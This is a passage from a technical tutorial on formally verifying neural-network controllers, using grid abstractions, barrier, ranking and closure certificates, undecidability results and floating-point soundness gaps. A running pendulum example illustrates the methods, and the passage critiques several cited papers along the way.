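Sampling verified the largest share of safe cells in every row, but that doesn't make it the best method, because this measure doesn't count unsafe cells that pass the check. Sampling includes only observed transitions, so it never adds a false edge. However, it can miss a real one, and the check may then pass for an unsafe cell.

In the pendulum's cell [0.8, 0.9], only states above about 0.894 are still in the cell one period later. These make up about 6% of the cell, so 20 random states miss the self-loop about a third of the time. Missing this edge does no harm, but an edge into an unsafe cell can be just as rare, and no finite number of samples can show that a transition is impossible rather than rare.

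One can still bound the total probability of the transitions not yet seen, called the missing mass. After N random states, let c be the number of transitions that have occurred exactly once. With probability at least 1 - δ, the missing mass is at most

c/N + (2√2 + √3)·√(ln(3/δ)/N).

The first term is a classical estimate based on the idea that if many transitions have occurred only once, many others have probably not occurred yet. The second term allows for chance. Peper and colleagues set δ = 0.01 and sampled until the bound fell below 0.01. This took about 1.4 million samples each for the spiral and mountain car and 19.3 million for the robot.

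They conclude that the model then contains every transition with a probability of at least 1%. This is true but uninformative, because each cell in a grid of 10,000 has a probability of only 0.01%, and a transition can't be more likely than the cell where it starts, so no transition reaches 1%. A more useful conclusion is that less than 1% of the state space, by volume, has a next step that the model lacks. Trajectories are not spread evenly over the space, so a dangerous one could still pass through that 1%.

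The data suggest that the models lacked some transitions. For the robot, the stopping rule implies that about 145,000 transitions, roughly a tenth of those found, had occurred only once. For the spiral, sampling gave 3.27 successors per cell and polytopes gave 3.64. Polytopes are exact for a linear system, so each extra successor is either a real transition that sampling missed or a cell that the image only touches at the border.

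Sampling can also replace the proof that trajectories leave a cell. If trajectories from a fraction q of the cell's states leave within K steps, the chance that trajectories from N random starting states all leave is q^N. This chance is below γ whenever q is below γ^(1/N). So if all N trajectories leave, q is at least γ^(1/N) with confidence 1 - γ.

The tutorial's example, with 100 starts and γ = 0.1, gives a result of 0.79 because it uses 1/10 as the exponent instead of 1/100. The correct value is 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977. The error understates the guarantee and does not affect the experiments, which used 469 starts and γ = 0.01 to show that at least 99% leave.

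The erasure proof requires every trajectory to leave the cell, so 99% is not enough. In the pendulum's cell [0.2, 0.3], the states above 0.2996, about 0.4% of the cell, need five samples to leave. A test of 100 random starts with K = 4 misses all of these states about two times in three, and then it supports a false bound. Running many tests also produces some errors by chance. Mountain car had about 370 self-loops with boxes, so at 99% confidence each, up to three or four of the certificates could be wrong.

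If the plant is unknown, a guarantee that holds only with some confidence may be the best available. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) proves that LTL properties carry over from its finite model, but only with a stated confidence. The bound on that confidence is multiplied by 1 - δ for every proposition missing from a state's label.

### The number of cells and adaptive grids

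A grid with n state variables and c cells per axis has c^n cells. At 100 cells per axis, that is 10,000 cells for two variables, a million for three, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2^n. Each cell also gets more edges as n grows, because an image that spans two cells along every axis touches 2^n cells.

In *S³*, by Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), million-cell abstractions of the robot took about 18 minutes to build. If each cell took the same time, a system with four variables would take about 30 hours and one with six would take 34 years. More computers would help, but any uniform grid fine enough to be useful would still be too large to build for the twelve-variable quadrotor used in verification competitions. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, also calls scalability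 the main difficulty, and notes that current algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

The computation a grid requires does not depend on how long the system runs. With unrolling, however, Hosseini and colleagues found that computation time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Adaptive grids need fewer cells than uniform ones. Proving the pendulum's specification without erasure takes 80 cells on a uniform grid, each about 0.025 wide, and 44 on a grid that halves cells only where necessary. If the borders can be placed freely, 29 cells are enough, with one covering the whole band and 14 on each side that get wider further from the band.

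*S³* automates this placement. It fixes the number of grid lines per axis and moves them by gradient descent. For each cell, it computes the real trajectory from the centre and a smooth approximation of the set the finite model can reach from that cell. It penalises the distance between the trajectory and the far side of that set. Evaluating this penalty takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, compared with 2 to 84 seconds for the exact mismatch. The program recomputes the edges afterwards, so every placement gives a sound model if the image bounds are sound.

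The experiments compared this with counterexample-guided refinement and with an older method that chooses one shape for all cells to minimise the number of successors. The table gives the verified share of the truly safe volume, with total running times in brackets.

| System | Cells | Refinement | One shape for all cells | Moved grid lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 10,000 | 0.939 (24 s) | 0.928 (0.3 s) | 0.932 (0.3 s) |
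| Mountain car | 4,900 | 0.130 (97 s) | 0.172 (14 s) | 0.234 (12 s) |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 0.436 (124 s) | 0.276 (21 s) | 0.300 (23 s) |
| Wheeled robot | 125,000 | 0.234 (1,924 s) | 0.220 (143 s) | 0.249 (140 s) |
| Wheeled robot | 1,000,000 | 0.452 (4,262 s) | 0.806 (1,128 s) | 0.786 (1,098 s) |

Moving the lines is fast and usually helps a little, but the number of cells matters far more. For the robot, eight times as many cells raised the share from 0.249 to 0.786, while at 125,000 cells the choice of method changed it by at most 0.03. Each line runs across the whole state space, so placing lines close together around an obstacle also adds narrow cells far from it. Refinement can split a single cell, which may be why it did best on mountain car with 10,000 cells.

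The mountain car here has continuous actions and a different trained network, so its results are not comparable with the tutorial's. The image bounds come from a Taylor expansion that requires the closed loop to be twice differentiable, but a ReLU network is not differentiable where two of its affine pieces meet. Linear bounds from a network verifier are safer for such a network.

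## Proving unbounded-time properties without a grid

The hand proof that the pendulum settles used induction and the fact that the distance from zero always shrinks, without any cells. Computer scientists have long proved properties of program loops in this way. They look for a certificate, a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities about a single step. If the inequalities hold at every state, they imply a conclusion about whole runs of any length.

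Let x⁺ denote the state one sampling period after x. For the pendulum under continuous feedback with τ = 0.1, |x⁺| is at most 0.905·|x|. The function V(x) = x² therefore satisfies V(x⁺) ≤ 0.819·V(x), and V is enough to prove the whole specification.

### Proving "always"

An inductive invariant is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state is in I.
2. If x is in I, then x⁺ is in I.
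3. Every state in I is safe.

By induction, no run ever leaves I. The set of all safe states often fails the second condition. The two-variable pendulum's square, for example, fails it because of its corners. The system can still be safe if no run reaches the states that cause the failure, but proving this requires finding a smaller set.

A barrier function B describes such a set by a formula, with I as the states where B(x) ≤ 0. The conditions become:

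- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

For the pendulum, B(x) = x² - 0.81 works. It is at most 0 for |x| ≤ 0.9 and positive for |x| > 1. If x² ≤ 0.81, then the square of the next state is at most 0.819·0.81, or about 0.66, so the interval |x| ≤ 0.9 is invariant.

### Proving "eventually"

A ranking function V measures how far a run still is from its goal. It must have a lower bound, and outside the goal it must satisfy

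V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) - ξ

for some fixed ξ > 0. A run that never reached the goal would push V below its lower bound, so every run gets there. ξ has to be fixed because real numbers can decrease forever without getting anywhere. A system that halves x in every step, for instance, never reaches 0 from x = 1, although x falls every time.

For the pendulum, the goal is the band |x| ≤ 0.25. Outside it, x² exceeds 0.0625 and falls by at least 18% each period, so ξ = 0.011 works. Since x² starts at no more than 0.81, the pendulum enters the band within 66 periods. The true number is at most 13, but proving "eventually" doesn't require a tight bound. The band is also invariant, by the same argument as for |x| ≤ 0.9, so the pendulum satisfies "eventually always |x| ≤ 0.25".

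A ranking function doesn't have to imply a common deadline for all starting states. For example, x' = x·(1 - x) has no common deadline for reaching 0.5, but V(x) = -ln x is a valid ranking function for it. V falls at a rate of at least 0.5 while x is below 0.5, and its starting value grows without bound as the starting state approaches 0.

### Including the disturbance allowance

With a disturbance allowance δ, the next state can be anywhere within δ of x⁺, and each inequality must hold for all of these states. The ranking condition becomes

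V(x⁺ + w) ≤ V(x) - ξ for every w with |w| ≤ δ.

The barrier condition changes in the same way. For the pendulum, the next state is at most 0.905·|x| + δ from zero, which gives these limits:

- |x| ≤ 0.9 remains invariant for δ up to about 0.086.
- |x| ≤ 0.25 remains invariant for δ up to about 0.024.
- x² falls by a fixed amount outside the band for any δ below about 0.024. With δ = 0.01, the amount is 0.0067.

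To also cover the time between samples, one can use the narrower band |x| ≤ 0.187 that the margin for δ = 0.01 requires. This band passes both tests.

Under continuous feedback there is a better way, which is to check the derivative of V instead of its change over a period. If a disturbance d acts on the pendulum's velocity, then x² changes at the rate

2x·(sin x - 2x + d).

Outside the band this is negative as long as |d| is less than about 0.253. The pendulum stops settling in the band at exactly this disturbance, so the certificate's bound is tight. The check doesn't require solving the differential equation. It also uses only the network's output, not its derivative, so it works for ReLU networks even though they are not differentiable everywhere.

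### Ranking on the product with an automaton

For other LTL formulas, one can combine the system with a Büchi automaton for the negated specification, as with a finite model, but keep the infinitely many states. The ranking function V(x, q) now depends on the state x and the automaton's state q. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, use two conditions:

- V never increases along a step of the product.
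- V decreases strictly whenever the step starts in an accepting state of the automaton.

Since V cannot decrease forever, a run can visit accepting states only finitely often. The automaton accepts no run, so no run violates the specification. When V takes real values, each decrease must again be at least some fixed ξ > 0. The conditions need to hold only at reachable states, so an inductive invariant can be used to exclude unreachable ones.

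In the pendulum's automaton, the accepting states are "unsettled" and "gone". The invariant |x| ≤ 0.9 rules out "gone". The function V(x, q) = x² never increases and falls by at least 0.011 from every unsettled state, so the system can visit "unsettled" only finitely many times.

Such a function counts the violations still to come rather than the time until they end. It can therefore handle the case that simulation could not, in which a disturbance may make p false once, at an unknown time. Let V be 1 until this violation has happened and 0 afterwards. V drops when a run leaves the only accepting state, which proves "eventually always p" without any deadline.

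Older methods used barrier functions to show that a run can never reach an accepting state. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) point out in *Closure Certificates* that this fails for any correct system that visits an accepting state even once. The pendulum is such a system, because a run from 0.9 begins unsettled.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) goes further and describes certificates on single states as inherently conservative for any property beyond safety. That seems too strong for ranking functions. If the closed loop has no disturbance and the automaton is deterministic, V can be the number of accepting visits still to come, which is finite whenever the specification holds. The main difficulty is that this function may have no convenient formula.

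### Closure certificates

A closure certificate is a function T(x, y) of two states that is at least 0 whenever some run leads from x to y. Murali and colleagues derive it from transition invariants, which Podelski and Rybalchenko introduced for programs in 2004. Two conditions guarantee that T covers all such pairs:

1. T(x, x⁺) ≥ 0 for every x. This covers pairs one step apart.
2. If T(x⁺, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0. This extends the cover by one step at a time.

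A third condition depends on the property. For safety, T(x0, y) ≤ -ξ for every initial state x0 and every unsafe state y. To show that runs visit a region only finitely often, T must be bounded, and for every initial state x0 and all y and z in the region:

if T(x0, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x0, z) ≤ T(x0, y) - ξ.

Each later visit to the region thus lowers T(x0, ·), which must stay at or above 0 along the run. For general LTL, the same conditions apply to pairs of product states.

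One closure certificate for the pendulum is T(x, y) = y² if y² ≤ 0.819·x², and -1 otherwise. Every y reachable from x satisfies y² ≤ 0.819·x², so the first two conditions hold. If y and z are both outside the band and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then z² is smaller than y² by at least 0.011, as the third condition requires.

The pendulum doesn't need a closure certificate, but some systems have a simple one and no simple barrier function. Murali and colleagues give an example with initial states 1, 3 and 5 and unsafe states 2 and 4, in which every state moves to 0. A barrier function would have to change sign four times between 1 and 5, which no quadratic polynomial can do. The linear function T(x, y) = -y is a closure certificate for this system.

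This example also shows a gap in the safety theorem. If 1 were both an initial and an unsafe state, T(x, y) = -y would still satisfy the theorem's conditions, which cover only states reached after at least one step. One has to check separately that no initial state is unsafe.

Working with pairs also lets a proof combine several measures of progress. A relation is well-founded if one can't follow it forever. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) explains why it is not enough to divide a system's steps among several well-founded relations. Suppose one relation contains only the step from 1 to 2 and another only the step from 2 to 1. A run can't follow either relation forever, but it can alternate between them forever. If the relations must cover every pair of states that a run connects, not just single steps, one of them must contain the pair (1, 1). That relation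 is then not well-founded, so the false proof fails.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) use this in *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* to replace the single function T with several. All of them must be at least 0 on connected pairs, but only one has to fall between two visits to the region, and it can be a different one each time. If a run visited the region infinitely often, we could label each pair of visits with a function that fell between them. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite set of visits would have the same label on every pair. That function would fall forever, which is impossible.

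In the safety example, a run goes from 0 to 2 to 4, while 1 and 3 are unsafe. T(0, y) must be negative at y = 1, non-negative at y = 2, negative at y = 3 and non-negative at y = 4, so no single quadratic in y works. Two quadratics work, because one can be negative at 1 and the other at 3.

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, instead use a sequence of functions. The first covers pairs of states one step apart, the second covers pairs two steps apart, and so on, until the last covers all longer distances. In the example, the first function would have to separate only state 2 from the unsafe states, and the second only state 4.

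All these papers treat plain dynamical systems, except *Control Closure Certificates*, which treats controllers still to be designed. None of their methods handles a system with a trained network in the control loop.

### Learning a candidate and checking it

Someone still has to find the function. The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a checker:

1. Choose a template, such as polynomials of degree 2 with unknown coefficients or a neural network with unknown weights.
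2. Sample some states and find parameters that satisfy the inequalities at all of them.
3. Give the candidate to a solver that searches the whole state set for a state that violates an inequality.
4. If the solver finds such a state, add it to the samples and return to the second step. If it proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate.

Suppose the template for the pendulum's ranking function is a·x + b·x², and the first samples are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The learner may propose V(x) = x, which decreases when the pendulum takes a step from any of the three. The solver then finds a counterexample at x = -0.5, where the next step takes the pendulum to about -0.45 and V increases. With this state among the samples, the learner can no longer propose V(x) = x. It may propose V(x) = x² next, which passes the solver's check.

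Soundness depends only on the solver's final check. The learner can use random samples, rounded arithmetic and a badly trained network, because a bad candidate only wastes time. But the solver must cover every state, with every output the controller can produce there and every allowed disturbance.

Murali and colleagues search for coefficients with either an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic have a solution, or a linear program. For the linear program, they replace the implications with stronger inequalities, such as T(x, y) ≥ λ·T(x⁺, y) with a fixed λ ≥ 0. This makes the search much faster but excludes some valid certificates. With either method, the loop may run forever because a continuous state set can always contain another counterexample.

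They also describe a method without a loop, which searches for polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore can't be negative. It requires polynomial dynamics, and neither the sine nor a ReLU network is a polynomial. Working with pairs of states also makes the optimisation larger. For a certificate of degree 4 with six state variables, it uses matrices with 91 rows, compared with 28 for a barrier function.

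In *Neural Model Checking*, the certificate itself is a neural network. Training minimises

relu(V(next) - V(current) + ε),

where ε is positive in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is zero exactly when the sampled steps satisfy the ranking conditions. A solver then checks a version of the network with rounded weights. Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 hardware verification tasks. For any time limit below five hours, it completed on average 60% more tasks than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, two academic model checkers, and 11% more than the leading commercial one. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* (2025) extends the method with a network that represents an invariant and a ranking function together. The systems in both papers are digital circuits, with no network controller. *Neural Closure Certificates* trains a network on data from a system whose equations are unknown.

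### Inductive invariants for network controllers

With a network in the loop, the solver's question combines a large piecewise affine function with the plant's motion. SMT solvers can't handle the network, and network verifiers can't handle the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore split the inductiveness condition in two, with a statement they call a bridge between the halves:

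1. If x is in I and the network outputs u, then the bridge holds for x and u.
2. If the bridge holds for x and u, then the next state is in I.

A bridge that constrains only u is usually too weak. For the pendulum, it would allow an input of 1.8 at x = 0.9. The algorithm therefore cuts I into boxes and uses a network verifier to bound the network's output on each. The bridge then consists of statements such as "x is between 0.45 and 0.9, and u is between -1.8 and -0.9". An SMT solver checks whether the next state from each box stays in I, and the algorithm halves any box that fails. If every state in some box leads outside I, the algorithm stops and reports that the candidate is not inductive.

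Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on neural-network controllers with two layers of up to 1,024 neurons each. The controllers steer an object through a two-dimensional maze, moving it at each step by 0.1 times the network's output. In a second version, noise multiplies each step by a factor between 0.5 and 1. They chose the candidate invariant by hand, using a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region. The table compares the method's running times with those of the SMT solver Z3, which had one hour to check the undivided condition.

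| Neurons | Z3 alone, no noise | Z3 alone, noise | With a bridge, no noise | With a bridge, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | timeout | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | timeout | 2.2 s, disproved | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | timeout | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The method proved 17 of the 18 candidate invariants inductive and disproved the other, across nine network sizes and both versions. The reachability program NNV also needed only a few seconds for the largest network without noise, but its result covered only 50 steps, while the invariant covers every step. The plant is very simple, with two variables and no dynamics of its own. The method also doesn't find the invariant or show that the object reaches its goal.

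Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, go beyond safety to omega-regular properties, which are those that Büchi automata can describe and include all of LTL. They use closure certificates to prove these properties for loops that contain a network controller. If the environment is noisy, they prove that the property holds with probability 1. Their prototype worked on several popular benchmarks. This is the most direct application of closure certificates to the kind of system considered here.

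### VerSAILLE

Engineers have already proved safe strategies for many plants, and it would be wasteful to search for new certificates. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse these proofs through a method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. The method has four steps:

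1. Take a control envelope, a rule that gives all permitted actions in each state, together with a proof in this logic that any controller obeying it is safe forever. The proof contains an inductive invariant.
2. Convert the envelope automatically into a formula about the state and the controller's output.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's output satisfies this formula at every state in the invariant.
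4. Conclude that the loop with the network is safe forever, by a general theorem.

For the pendulum, an envelope for |x| ≤ 0.9 would require an input of about -0.78 or lower at x = 0.9 to cancel gravity. The network outputs -1.8 there and passes, while the weaker controller -0.5x fails. The third step examines only the network, which is enough because the property comes from a proof about the plant.

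The formulas contain polynomials and many nested cases, while network verifiers require linear constraints in a standard form. To translate between them, a second algorithm, Mosaic, divides the input space into regions, replaces the polynomials with piecewise linear bounds, and sends each region to a verifier. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region on which the network is affine and checks the original polynomials there exactly. This removes false alarms without running an SMT solver on the whole network. In the collision-avoidance study, a simple expansion of the formula could have produced 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

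That study used trained networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with six layers of 45 neurons. The previous advisory determines which network is active. Teuber and colleagues assumed an intruder in level flight and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each, and the other six failed.

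For each of the six networks that failed, the program listed every region of states with an unsafe advisory, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. This took 3.7 to 5.5 hours, although the first violation appeared after 2 to 83 minutes. In one case the system advised the pilot to climb, then to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The two successful networks also had violations when the intruder climbed or descended. The analysis left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so these two networks passed only for the other advisories.

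The largest network in the paper has 270 ReLU units. In a further test, on a simulated airship, a controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the state space, because it could not handle certain rare gusts.

VerSAILLE needs two programs, a theorem prover for the plant and a verifier for the network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object that people had to join the two results by hand, which can introduce mismatches. Their language, Vehicle, generates both the verifier's query and the theorem prover's assumption from one specification.

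The test case is a device that chooses drug doses using a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The network must keep the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose within the safe limit. The verifier Marabou proved that it does, and a proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq extends this result by induction to any number of doses. The proof assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the result.

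### Compared with a grid

A certificate replaces the graph of cells, and Abate sees this as a way to reduce the explosion in the number of states. The check may still divide the state space into boxes, but the condition on each box is easier to meet. In a grid, the pendulum must cross a cell within one period, or the cell gets a self-loop. When checking x², it is enough to show that x² decreases by any amount in each box.

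Under sample-and-hold control, eight boxes are enough to prove the pendulum's whole specification, even if the calculation treats state and input as independent within each box. The boxes have borders at 0, ±0.125, ±0.25, ±0.45 and ±0.9. The finite model needed 20 cells when self-loops were erased and at least 29 when they were kept.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the right kind of function. No linear ranking function exists for the pendulum, because a·x would have to decrease on both sides of zero. A search among linear functions therefore fails, even though the specification holds and x² proves it. We can't conclude anything about the system from a failed search. Unlike a failed check on a grid, it doesn't produce a run to examine, so the only option is to try a larger template.

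Larger templates are easier to fit but harder to check, especially when both the certificate and the controller are neural networks. In *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the certificate's conditions while the system runs. This avoids searching all states, but it replaces a proof in advance with a monitor that covers only the states the system visits.

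## What a pass and a failure each establish

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that drove a simulated car 1,000 times without reaching an unsafe state. Their reachability analysis nevertheless reported a possible violation after three time steps. Their program then took 42 seconds to change the controller's action in 39 cells of its grid, and the new controller passed. The test runs had almost never visited several of these cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault, or the bounds may have been too loose.

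A failure can mean either that the controller violates the specification or that the transition system is too coarse to prove that it doesn't. A designer who is free to change the controller can proceed without knowing which, but anyone judging a finished controller needs to know.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Some failures occur because the problem is undecidable, not because the bounds are loose. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no program can correctly determine, for every loop with a ReLU network, whether the loop can reach an unsafe state. This holds even if the plant is trivial.

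The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is zero, or jump to another line if it is zero. These machines can still carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

A ReLU network can perform one step of such a machine. Its inputs are the current line p and the two counters, and its outputs are their next values. For example, the expression

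a = relu(p - ℓ + 1) - 2·relu(p - ℓ) + relu(p - ℓ - 1)

equals 1 if the machine is on line ℓ and 0 if it is on any other line. To add 1 to a counter c on line ℓ, the network outputs c + a. To subtract 1, it outputs relu(c - a). For a jump, relu(a - c) equals 1 exactly when the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is zero. The plant only has to pass the network's output back as the next state. The loop then reaches the line "stop" if and only if the machine stops, so a program that could always decide reachability could also decide whether any machine stops. A network with three inputs, six hidden layers and integer weights is enough, with a single starting state.

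The counters can grow without limit, but the problem remains undecidable even when the state is restricted to a bounded set. As Schilling and Zimmermann mention, Siegelmann and Sontag proved a similar result in 1991 for networks whose units output values between 0 and 1. Such a unit is the difference of two ReLU units, relu(z) - relu(z - 1). In a bounded set, the machine has to store its memory in the digits of the state, using finer digits as the memory grows.

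For some plants, the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a program can find every violation but may run forever if there is none. If the plant is affine and the initial and unsafe sets are polyhedra, the states reachable in one step form a finite union of polyhedra, which a program can compute exactly. It can repeat this for each further step and stop as soon as one of these sets intersects the unsafe set. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this result to every plant whose behaviour a Büchi automaton can describe when states and inputs are encoded as infinite binary strings. This includes plants that switch between finitely many affine modes, such as some models of adaptive cruise control. The result does not cover the pendulum, because its dynamics include a sine.

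### A finite model that is accurate in both directions

The undecidability proof for bounded sets depends on arbitrarily fine digits, which a disturbance of any fixed size would destroy. This suggests asking a slightly less exact question. Liu first proved a discrete-time version in the earlier paper on robust abstractions, and then showed that this approach works for controller design.

Let the δ-loop be the closed loop with a velocity disturbance of up to δ. By Liu's theorem, for any δ2 greater than δ1, there is a sampling period and a finite model that over-approximates the δ1-loop and is over-approximated by the δ2-loop. The theorem requires bounded state and input sets and a plant that is Lipschitz on them with constant L. Ordinary finite abstractions guarantee only that the model over-approximates the loop, so their counterexamples can be spurious.

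Liu's theorem is about choosing inputs. The version below follows the same steps for a fixed network under sample-and-hold control, but it is not in the paper. It replaces the input grid with the network's Lipschitz constant K_N.

1. Divide the state set into cells of width η. From the centre q of each cell, take one Euler step to the point q + τ·f(q, N(q)).
2. Draw an edge to every cell whose centre is close enough to this point. "Close enough" has to cover the size of both cells, the different commands that the network gives within a cell, the disturbance δ1 and the error of Euler's method. The model then contains every step of the δ1-loop.
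3. Now take any edge, any state x in its first cell and any state y in its second. The undisturbed trajectory from x ends at some x', and both x' and y lie near the Euler point. They are at most G apart, where

   G = η·(1 + e^(Lτ)) + (δ1/L + K_N·η)·(e^(Lτ) - 1) + 2M·(e^(Lτ) - Lτ - 1)/L

   and M is the top speed.
4. Bend the trajectory so that it ends at y, by adding a drift that grows steadily from zero to y - x'. The drift needs an extra velocity of at most G/τ. The bent path also runs through slightly different states, where the plant's velocity differs by at most L·G. The δ2-loop can therefore follow the bent path if

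   G·(L + 1/τ) < δ2.

With η = τ², the left side approaches δ1 as τ shrinks, so a small enough τ always satisfies the inequality. The bent paths must also stay inside the state set.

Each bent path can start anywhere in its cell and end anywhere in the next, so the paths for successive edges join up. Every run of the model is therefore a run of the δ2-loop. If the check fails, the δ2-loop really does violate the specification, after a strengthening by

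ε = η + (2M + δ1 + δ2)·τ/2.

The strengthening is needed because the labels lose some margin when results pass from the loop to the model and again when they pass back.

In one version of the pendulum, the controller reads the state every 0.02 time units. With η = 0.0004, δ1 = 0 and M = 1.23, the left side of the inequality is about 0.067, so δ2 = 0.07 is allowed, and ε is about 0.026. Under a disturbance of 0.07, the pendulum settles within about 0.07 of zero, far inside the strengthened band of 0.224. The theorem therefore guarantees in advance that this model will pass the check without any self-loops being erased. The model has 5,000 cells, but about 400 would be enough with tight image bounds.

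The model can still fail when the undisturbed loop meets its specification. For example, if the network's output is always 0.24 too high, the undisturbed pendulum settles at about 0.238, just inside the band of 0.25, but an additional disturbance of 0.07 can push it out. The 5,000-cell model may then fail, and that failure would be correct for the δ2-loop. A finer model narrows the range of such cases but never eliminates it.

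The proof also makes τ small, which changes the loop if τ is the controller's period. Liu solves this by dividing a fixed control period into shorter steps that all use the same input. Doing the same with a fixed network, the model would have to store the held command in its state. If δ1 = 0, one can instead keep τ fixed and replace Euler's method with a more accurate reachability bound. G then shrinks with η and the bound's error, but the time margin in ε no longer shrinks.

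### The printed example

Liu illustrates the design theorem with a car that has three state variables, L = 1.2674 and M = 1.5574. According to the paper, a sampling period of 0.2 is short enough for δ2 = 0.1, with a strengthening of 0.02. The paper's own inequalities do not confirm this. With δ1 = 0 and grids of width τ² for both states and inputs, they give:

| Sampling period τ | Left side, which must be below 0.1 | Strengthening ε |
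|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.032 |

The printed 0.2 is probably a misplaced decimal point, although ε is still larger than stated at 0.02. (The value of L is also too small for the effect of the steering angle near full lock, but correcting it only raises 0.083 to about 0.084.)

At τ = 0.02 the cells are 0.0004 wide. The car's position ranges over a square of side 10 and its heading over a full circle, so the grid has almost ten trillion cells. The theorem is valuable because it shows that a failed check can, in principle, be made informative. In practice, nobody would build a model this large, and most failed checks come from models for which only the first half of the theorem holds. After such a failure, one still has to test the reported run on the real loop.

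### What a pass assumes

A pass applies to the mathematical model of the control loop. It carries over to the physical loop if the plant's equation is right, the controller reads the exact state at the exact sampling time, its processor computes in exact real arithmetic, and the system stays in the region the proof covers. These conditions never hold exactly, but a disturbance allowance can absorb the differences, provided each one amounts to a bounded error in the state's rate of change.

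With sample-and-hold control and τ = 0.1, the pendulum's landing allowance of 0.01 covers velocity disturbances of up to 0.095. This is how some plausible errors could use it up, with K_N = 2, K_u = 1 and M = 2.84, the top speed over all states and inputs:

| Error | Size | Bound on the velocity error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of gravity in the model | 2% | 0.02·sin 1 | 0.017 |
| Sensor reading | 0.01 | K_u·K_N·0.01 | 0.020 |
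| Rounding of the command | 0.001 | K_u·0.001 | 0.001 |
| Delay between reading and command | 0.001 | K_u·K_N·M·0.001 | 0.006 |
| Variation in the length of a period | 0.001 | see below | 0.029 |

The total is 0.073, which leaves 0.022 for wind. Adding the worst-case amounts is pessimistic because they rarely occur together, but a proof has to cover the case where they do.

In the bound for the delay, each period starts when the command takes effect. By then the reading is 0.001 time units old and the state has moved by at most M·0.001, so the delay acts like a sensor error of at most that size.

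Some errors do not fit into such a table. A motor that responds slowly has its own state, and if the model omits that state, the resulting velocity error may have no useful bound. It is better to add the motor to the plant model.

### Periods of varying length

Suppose a period lasts τ + r instead of τ. Liu replays the trajectory at a different speed, so that it passes through the same states but takes exactly τ. This changes the velocity slightly, and an additional disturbance can account for the change.

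The printed bound on this disturbance is |r|/(τ - |r|). This can't be right, since it is a pure number and the disturbance is a velocity. The proof loses the speed when it bounds the difference between the two velocities. With the speed restored, the additional disturbance is at most

(M + δ1)·|r| / (τ - |r|)

where δ1 is the disturbance already present. For M = 2.84, τ = 0.1 and r = 0.001, this is about 0.029, while the printed formula gives 0.010. The loop's own top speed of 1.23 would reduce the cost to about 0.013.

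The comparison restarts in each period, so r may differ between periods. Replaying a trajectory preserves the order of events, so it does not change whether any LTL formula without "next" holds. It can change whether deadlines are met, because small delays add up over many periods.

This approach works only for small variations in the period. If the controller misses a reading, the period doubles and the replay has to run at twice the speed. This uses up the full top speed of 2.84, about 30 times the whole allowance, even though the pendulum works well with a period of 0.2. In such cases, giving the model two possible steps from each state, one for each length of the period, is better.

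### Rounding and the order of operations

Network verifiers usually bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic. A processor rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^53 + 1 - 2^53. In double precision with downward rounding, this is 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first.

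They used such effects to build classifiers that detect the order or precision of the computation and change their behaviour in response. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks. Even a verifier that uses exact arithmetic has this problem, because it analyses a different function from the one that runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

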